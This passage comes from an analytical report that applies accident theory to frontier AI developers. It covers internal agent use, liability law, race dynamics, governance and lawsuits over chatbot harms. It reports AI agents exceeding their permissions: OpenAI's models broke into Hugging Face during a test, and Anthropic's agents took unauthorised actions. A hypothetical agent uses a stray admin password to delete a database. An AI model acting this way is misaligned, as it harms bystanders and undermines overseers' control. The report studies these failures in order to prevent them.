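Developers also use their models internally, often before anyone outside can, and this third role is growing quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

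The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at a little over $600 in mid-August. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every day, though running time is weak evidence of how good their work was.

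Anthropic also uses its own models internally. The Rundown AI reports the company's estimate that Claude models led less than 1% of its work on developing AI in February but 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. Internal use also extends beyond research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use at the company rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold among lawyers between November 2025 and June 2026.

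Before a release, agents could damage the developer's own systems, or get out of a test and damage somebody else's. They could also introduce a fault into the next model. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks. If an agent overlooks a sign that training has gone wrong, and no person notices either, the new model may carry the fault into its work on its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that models able to build their successors without people might increase the risk of humans losing control.

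That last path is still hypothetical, and people could still block it. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the six months to July, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The other two kinds of accident have already happened. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models compromised part of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that none of the models that broke into Hugging Face were meant for public release. Hugging Face was a bystander, or in Perrow's terms, a third-party victim. A safety review just before a product launch would have come too late to help it.

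OpenAI's response shows how much an operator can do. It deactivated one prototype, shut down the service its training runs used and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August, it added further restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers' use of computing power on Astra-class models for this kind of work fell by 59.2% the following week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the controls changed which models researchers worked on but hardly reduced the total amount of work. We know this because OpenAI chose to publish the figures, as there was no airline or other separate operator that had them.

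OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for these documents to be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal would add a check at the stage where the July accident happened, but the check would be weak if developers alone judged their own arguments.

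### How the law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, though one company can be both. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

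The division matters most for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately. A manufacturer would then hear about faults from its operators, much as in aviation.

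Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A frontier developer could therefore avoid much of this responsibility with a sentence in its terms of use. The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model to agree in writing on information and assistance, which may limit the effect of this exemption.

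None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties apply from August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

Open-weight models fit the scheme awkwardly. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. After a smaller change, the original developer is still the only provider, even though it doesn't control the modified copy.

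American law has no single equivalent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, places its safety duties on the companies that train frontier models and gives deployers none. It does cover developers' internal use of their models, since the largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by requiring large developers to be technically able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A developer could do this for the copies it runs, but not for those other people have downloaded. The bill would also require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This rule might not have covered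 the Hugging Face break-in, which the bill's sponsors cite, because it began in a test.

### Who could have stopped the agent?

Suppose an online retailer buys an AI agent from a software company, which built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The developer also serves the model. An employee asks the agent to delete duplicate customer records. The agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, finds an administrator's password in a stray file, and deletes the database along with its backups.

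| Party | What it could have done | What it could not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, in training | Trained the model to ask before irreversible actions, tested whether it uses passwords nobody gave it, and warned customers of known failures | The permissions that each customer grants |
| Developer, in serving | Looked for similar deletions among its customers, and withdrawn a version that caused them | The retailer's own systems |
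| Software company | Built the product so that it could not delete records without a separate confirmation | The model's training, and the retailer's stray passwords |
| Retailer | Kept backups where the agent could not reach them, and tried the agent on a copy first | The model and the product's code |
| Employee | Named the right database and read the agent's plan | Almost everything else |

The retailer had the simplest remedy, a separate backup, with which it could have recovered from the deletion whatever the model did. The software company's confirmation step would have protected all its customers, and better training could have protected the customers of every product built on the model. If the software company had been running an open-weight model, it would have had to install any later correction from the developer to benefit from it. The EU's duties for deployers would probably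 not apply even after 2027, because tidying a shop's records is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The employee had the least control but could still get the blame. Kroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where a chatbot recommends the wrong drug and the nurse who missed the mistake gets the blame. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. Factory owners and machine designers once blamed injured workers, until designers adopted the better principle that if safety depends on something the operator does, the machine should not continue until the operator has done it. The software company's confirmation step follows that principle, but a warning in the manual to be careful does not.

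Deployers can evidently prevent many accidents, but they are too varied to judge as a single industry. A bank, a hospital and a shop have different regulators and different reasons to be careful. Frontier developers are a small group of companies in similar positions, and their decisions affect all the deployers who depend on them. When developers use their own models internally, there is no outside deployer to prevent an accident. This report therefore judges the developers and treats deployers as part of their environment, as airlines are part of an aircraft manufacturer's.

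In the example, the missing backup counts against the retailer. It would also count against the developer if the developer had encouraged customers to give agents that much access, or had known of similar deletions and not changed the model.

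## Do competition, profit and ownership push developers to cut safety margins?

A developer may know that its model sometimes deletes the wrong database and still not fix the problem because that would delay the next release. This would be production pressure, which Perrow named as one cause of preventable accidents.

Perrow didn't think accidents required production pressure. In *Accidents, Normal*, the purest system accident is one where nobody was in a hurry and nobody did anything seriously wrong. Production pressure matters because it makes small failures more common, which gives them more chances to combine. If an accident needs three independent failures on the same day, each with a 1% chance, it has a one in a million chance of happening that day. If haste doubles each failure's chance to 2%, the accident becomes eight times as likely.

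According to Kroll and colleagues, the Chernobyl plant put off a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories would have enough power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The delay created a hazard that the late shift did not recognise.

Competition can have the same effect in aviation. Barkett and colleagues trace the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to Airbus's announcement of a new version of its A320. Boeing could have responded with a new aircraft, but putting larger engines on the old 737 was faster and cheaper, and airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Two aircraft crashed after the software reacted to faulty sensor data.

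### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far competing AI teams would cut their precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

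A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If four teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 all start with complete safety, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself, each has a one in four chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.5, so the team gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 on average. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the quarter of cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its average payoff by 0.0025. The gain is twice the reduction, so the team lowers its safety, and the others reason in the same way.

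As safety falls, winning becomes less attractive because it is more likely to end in disaster. When every team is at s = 0.5, a team that makes another small cut gains 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 and loses the same amount, so the teams stop cutting. Each team still has a one in four chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 50%. All four would have been better off staying at complete safety.

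In general, the teams settle at s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

Because the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, two teams are as dangerous as four teams with half the enmity. Raising μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. If μ were 2 in the four-team example, no team would cut safety.

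Information about capability raises the chance of disaster. The chance is 50% if none of the four teams knows any team's capability, 68% if each knows only its own, and 61% if everyone knows everyone's. In this last case, the leader can be completely safe with a lead of 0.5, but only half as safe with a lead of 0.25. AI developers publish test scores for their models, so they can see roughly how close their rivals are.

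These percentages depend on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that there is one race with one prize, and that nobody outside the race punishes carelessness, so they are not forecasts. Real developers release many models, share the market with rivals and can lose customers after a failure. If buyers or employees preferred a safer developer, precautions could help a team win.

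Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition for staff already spreads responsible practices between AI companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because leading researchers can easily change jobs, but Amodei is praising his own company's strategy and doesn't count the practices that spread this way. He also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". And he says a company does more to improve others' practices when it is in the lead, which gives even a careful developer a reason to race.

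### Do developers take enough time?

Short intervals between releases leave developers less time to learn from one model's failures before the next one is out. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model on April 7, 2026, and released a version to the public nine weeks later. By November 9 it had published the safety documentation for another release, Mythos 5.2. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment risk at OpenAI, warned in July that at the current pace, a new model that significantly raised the stakes of misuse and misalignment would come out every couple of weeks.

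But they don't prove that developers test less. Anthropic spent those nine weeks holding Mythos back from the public, partly because the model was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). There is little evidence about testing time. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its 2023 model. OpenAI had also automated some of its tests, so it may have been doing similar checks in less time or testing less thoroughly.

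In 2024, Anthropic loosened its schedule for safety evaluations. Its policy had required a full round every three months, which the company found made teams test often instead of thoroughly. It finished one round three days late and says the extra time produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (Anthropic, 2026), where elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. This was a sensible way to relieve the pressure on testers, but it also allowed more time to pass between checks, and a company with more testers could have kept the shorter interval.

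When the public version of Mythos came out in June, critics objected that Anthropic was quietly downgrading certain requests, and the company changed course. The critics were complaining about secrecy, not missing safeguards, but secrecy can also be a safety problem because a deployer can't properly test a product without knowing which model is answering.

Later in the year, both companies slowed down somewhat. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, which it had concluded only the night before. The company then slowed Astra's release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

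Anthropic paused some training and hacking tests after three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that from April it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

Most of these measures followed a failure or an alarming test result, but Anthropic's next delay did not. In November, the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from advancing the models to alignment and other safety projects, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models,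 according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. This is evidence against the theory that investors always punish caution. But one rise in a share price is weak evidence, and investors may have taken the pause as a sign of how powerful the next model would be.

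A developer can also hold back a release without giving up much speed. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, a model stronger than its public ones. But its staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding the model kept it from criminals, but did nothing to prevent the kind of accident that had just happened to OpenAI, whose unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. The model could also still help Anthropic build its successor. A delay in training sets a developer back more, so it is better evidence that the company will accept a real loss.

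Leading developers have so far shown they will pause for weeks, but nobody knows whether one would wait a year while its rivals carried on.

### What if a rival is careless?

Safety frameworks offer some evidence about longer delays, because in them developers state, before the pressure arrives, what they intend to do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

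Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

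Anthropic now firmly commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The main test for such models is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress or Anthropic expects it to.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
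| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise in Anthropic's policy applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when Armstrong and colleagues would expect the leader to cut safety the most. In their model, being completely safe is worthwhile only for a developer with a large lead, and Anthropic's policy follows much the same logic.

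The policy does say that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and the November delay shows that it sometimes will. But the company can decide each case afresh, under whatever pressure it faces at the time. Kroll and colleagues think safety concerns hold up better when an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat them as decisive.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. The documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that model probably had not met it. Anthropic's promise to delay also depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close, which will be hard to get while other companies release comparable models.

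By Barkett and colleagues' test, the February rewrite looks more like drift than learning, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason. Other changes look more like learning. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body discussed below, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, after four between September 2023 and May 2025. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but it makes each promise less reliable.

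OpenAI's framework also lets the company "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

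OpenAI's conditions would make the clause hard to abuse if someone else enforced them, but OpenAI itself judges both its rival's safeguards and the effect of weakening its own. Governments that compete to register ships face a similar temptation to weaken their standards. In both cases the reasoning is sound for each party alone, since one developer can't make the whole industry safe by stopping. But if several developers adopt such clauses, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

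### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers said in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. It had more than 1,200 signatures a day after publication, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

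Some of the people who set the pace of AI development signed the statement, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Some of the personal comments went much further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AIs reaches a critical point, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

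These employees know more than almost anyone about how AI companies make decisions. They come from rival companies, and it's unusual for so many to agree publicly that their industry may be moving too fast. In Perrow's account of shipping, neither the crews nor the owners could have organised anything similar.

But the signatories also have their own interests. Many of them probably own shares in their companies. They asked for tools that might allow a slowdown later, so they gave up little by signing. If governments did slow all frontier development, the leading companies might find it easier to stay ahead of newcomers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, so it was not simply a protest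 by workers against their managers.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises similar doubts about an earlier appeal. On June 4, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, days after it reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Its warning that AI may soon build its own successors is also a striking claim about what its products can do. Given the timing, the appeal can't count as testimony against the company's own interest. But the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere, and Amodei was working on AI risks years before the company existed.

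The letter is also convenient for executives because if competition forces every company to hurry, no executive is to blame for hurrying. Yet OpenAI paused its largest training run within a month of the letter, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, both without waiting for an international agreement. The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel strong pressure, but it is an exaggeration if it means that no company can slow down alone.

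Some signers recognized this, including John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who wrote that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

### Who can overrule management?

Managers might want to hurry because of competition, and a company's ownership determines whether anyone above them can make them slow down or go faster. Perrow said little about shareholders, so this part of the comparison extends his argument.

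Anthropic has the most unusual arrangement. Its filing to go public in October 2026 gives ordinary shareholders almost no control, Fortune reported that month. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company. They lose that control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

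This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might demand faster releases, but it also protects the founders from shareholders who might demand more caution. The trust is the only body outside management with much formal power over the founders, and it acts mainly by choosing directors. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, whose own approval isn't required. The trust's powers have no end date, but an amendment can change them.

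The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal gain from a high share price. They may still want a high price so they can give more. Investors without a meaningful vote still have some influence, because a company that needs money for computing power has to persuade someone to provide it.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has had the power to appoint and remove OpenAI's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, management can approve or reject safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

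OpenAI's history shows that a board may be unable to use its formal powers if employees side with the chief executive. The nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The dispute was not a clear contest between safety and profit. The freedom to change jobs lets researchers leave a careless company, but at OpenAI it also gave employees the power to defeat the board.

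The other two companies belong to larger ones.

| Developer | Who can overrule its management | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board with a majority chosen by the trust; the founders' special share on most other matters | The founders also run the company |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, through the directors it appoints | Staff and investors may refuse to go along, as in 2023 |
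| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent company, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes | Alphabet also sells products built on DeepMind's models |
| xAI | SpaceX, which has owned it since February 2026 and which Elon Musk leads and controls | Musk sets the pace himself, so nobody above him can slow it |

Alphabet and SpaceX earn money from other businesses, so they could afford to delay releasing a model. That may matter, since Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. But either company could also use that money to race for longer, and could put a delayed model into many products at once.

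None of these arrangements gives safety decisions to someone who would clearly gain from caution and could enforce it. Anthropic's trust comes closest, because its trustees have no direct stake in the share price and can change who sits on the board. They have not yet had to show publicly that they would use this power against the founders. At Alphabet and SpaceX, much depends on the judgement of one or two people, so a cautious owner could make the company very safe, but the next owner might not.

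### Is it better to have only a few developers?

A handful of large AI developers should be easier to supervise than the shipping industry, which had tens of thousands of ships and a great many owners. Inspectors could not watch every ship, and few customers would know the name of a company whose ship had sunk. An outside evaluator could work inside each AI developer, as Amodei proposes. Each developer also has a famous name to protect. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

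In the race model, concentration also usually reduces the risk of disaster. In the four-team example, a merger of two teams lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%. Four or five companies can also negotiate much more easily than thousands can. But a merger does little good if it leaves two bitterly hostile rivals. Mergers among American companies would also leave their Chinese competitors in the race, and Axios notes that those competitors' open-weight models are closing the gap.

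Large companies also have more influence over their regulators. Barkett and colleagues argue that the developers with the most to gain from loose standards have the most say in setting them. Lobbying is one reason they give. Another is that people learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by building them, so a regulator may have to rely on the companies' own experts.

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, it let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis that it was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns. This happened even though Boeing had decades of experience and a reputation to protect, and regulators knew whom to watch because Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners.

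A government may hesitate to stop a company that much of the economy depends on. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. No shipowner was ever in that position, because the rest of the trade carried on when a government detained one unsafe tanker.

Concentration alone does not make an industry error-inducing or error-avoiding. Shipping was fragmented and had many preventable accidents. Aircraft manufacturing is highly concentrated, and it produced both the 737 MAX and the airliners that large airlines used to build their safety record. Aircraft manufacturers deal with airlines that can buy from a competitor, pilots with strong unions, and passengers who may refuse to fly. Power in AI is concentrated among the developers, and their safety will depend partly on whether customers, employees and the people they harm become strong enough to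 oppose them.

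## Who is harmed when AI fails, and can they force developers to change?

An industry learns faster from its accidents when the people it hurts are influential, organised or paying customers, because they can demand explanations and take their money elsewhere. The neighbours of a chemical plant at Seveso in northern Italy had little of that power. According to Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche knew that making a certain pesticide also produced dioxin, a powerful poison. It would not allow production in Switzerland, where it was based, so it used the plant in Italy. Officials there were told to pay neighbours readily for farm animals that died. When the reactor exploded one weekend, a safety device protected the plant by releasing the poison through a stack. The poison drifted over the nearby community, and the officials told no one, which prevented a panic.

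A frontier developer can't choose its victims like this, since people all over the world use its models. But some of the people it harms have much more power over it than others.

### Four classes of victim

Perrow devised his classes for ships, aircraft and power plants, but they fit AI reasonably well.

| Class | Who belongs to it in AI | Example | Power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party (operators) | Staff who run or supervise models | In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised part of its own research systems, with no known injury to staff | Strong for sought-after researchers, weak for a deployer's employees |
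| Second-party (users) | People who rely on a chatbot or agent | Adam Raine, 16, whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide | They can leave or sue |
| Third-party (bystanders) | People and companies that never chose the product | Suzanne Adams, 83, killed by a son whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly fed | They can sue or ask a government for help |
| Fourth-party (future generations) | People not yet born | None so far; the harm is projected | None |

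AI differs most from aviation in the first row. Unlike a pilot, an engineer who releases a dangerous chatbot is in no more danger than anyone else.

The fourth row is a projection. Perrow was thinking of harms such as radiation damage to children not yet born. The AI equivalent would be a catastrophe that killed most people or left humans permanently unable to control AI. Nothing like this has happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

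Choosing a product doesn't necessarily mean accepting its risks. Perrow distinguished active risks from passive ones, where people can't control their own safety and somebody else usually makes the profit. In notes on his book, CAIDA, an internet research centre, classed internet use as a passive risk for most people, many of whom don't know they are taking it. A teenager who starts using a chatbot for help and ends up confiding in it is probably in the same position.

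### Who appears in the lawsuits?

Lawsuits offer some of the most detailed evidence about the people chatbots may have hurt. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that by early September 2026, people had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other mental or physical harm. Most concerned ChatGPT. People present at one school shooting in Canada filed another 30 in a single day. Because at least a large share of the suits came from one event, the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of accidents.

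Many of these cases involve suicide, and the victims include adults. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits filed together that November on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Other cases involve medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

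These are allegations, and they form a skewed sample. Families are more likely to sue if someone has died or if they have found the conversations on a phone or computer. People who lose a little money rarely sue, and job applicants may never learn that an employer used a model to reject them. ChatGPT also has so many users that some would die by suicide whatever it told them. The lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate, or whether OpenAI is more careless than rivals with fewer users.

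### What have users and their families won?

Families who sue usually claim negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care. Many also claim strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. However, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service, not a product.

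The families made some progress on this question in 2025, when a federal court in Florida accepted that Character.AI's app may count as a product, according to a summary by George Mason University (2026). Megan Garcia had sued the start-up, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google. Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots there, and Google later rehired them.

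The case never produced a verdict. In January 2026, both companies agreed in principle to settle it and several others, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). They did not disclose the terms or admit liability in the filings. A settlement may suit the families, but other people learn less from it than from the shipping trials Leo Tasca studied.

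Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations because it already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they are right, the company protected copyright owners, who are organised and can afford lawyers, before it protected suicidal teenagers.

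OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This is a serious defence, since it is hard to know whether a safer chatbot would have changed the outcome for a person already at risk. But the referrals could also help his parents, because they suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and that OpenAI had not designed it to end the conversation.

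In February 2026, a San Francisco court combined twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The judge has since approved a joint team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. The families are now organised, unlike the crews and cargo owners in Perrow's account of shipping, but they don't yet know whether they will win. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, was among the parents still waiting for an outcome when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on December 1.

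Companies have changed their products in the meantime. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers. OpenAI announced parental controls and began developing a way to estimate users' ages, according to NewsNation's *Google, chatbot start-up to settle teen suicide, self-harm lawsuits* (2026). Both companies acted before any verdict, so the threat of losing in court may have been enough. But bad publicity and testimony to Congress by Garcia and other parents may also have contributed, and we can't separate their effects. The changes mainly protect minors, although OpenAI says it has also improved how ChatGPT responds to distressed users of any age.

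### Bystanders have a harder case

Bystanders who sue a developer must usually explain why it owed them a duty of care, and often a human attacker directly caused their injuries. They may also lack access to the attacker's conversations with the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's son beat and strangled her in Connecticut in August 2025 and then killed himself. That December, Fortune (2025) reported her heirs' claim that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Their complaint drew on conversations he had posted on social media, according to Courthouse News. Without those posts, they might have known much less about what the chatbot told him.

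His own estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause that case because the heirs' suit would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether OpenAI is to blame.

When bystanders sue, OpenAI's main defence is that it could not have foreseen the crime. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

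That defence is weaker in the case of Tumbler Ridge, the small town in British Columbia where an 18-year-old killed five students and a teacher in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI did not tell the police, for which Sam Altman has apologised. The victims accuse the company of failing to alert the authorities and of aiding the attack. They also allege that public-relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police, which OpenAI denies. Newsday reported that, according to their complaints, the victims learned about the flagged account only because employees leaked the story to a newspaper.

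OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the suits in favour of Canada's courts. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports its argument that the police, doctors and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel them to testify. This is a fair point about the causes of the shooting, but the central dispute is about who at OpenAI decided not to call the police, and most of the evidence on that is presumably in California.

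British Columbia's government has since sided with the victims. The premier accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), and the province then filed its own lawsuit against the company. Few bystanders can expect a government to do this, and British Columbia did it only after one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history.

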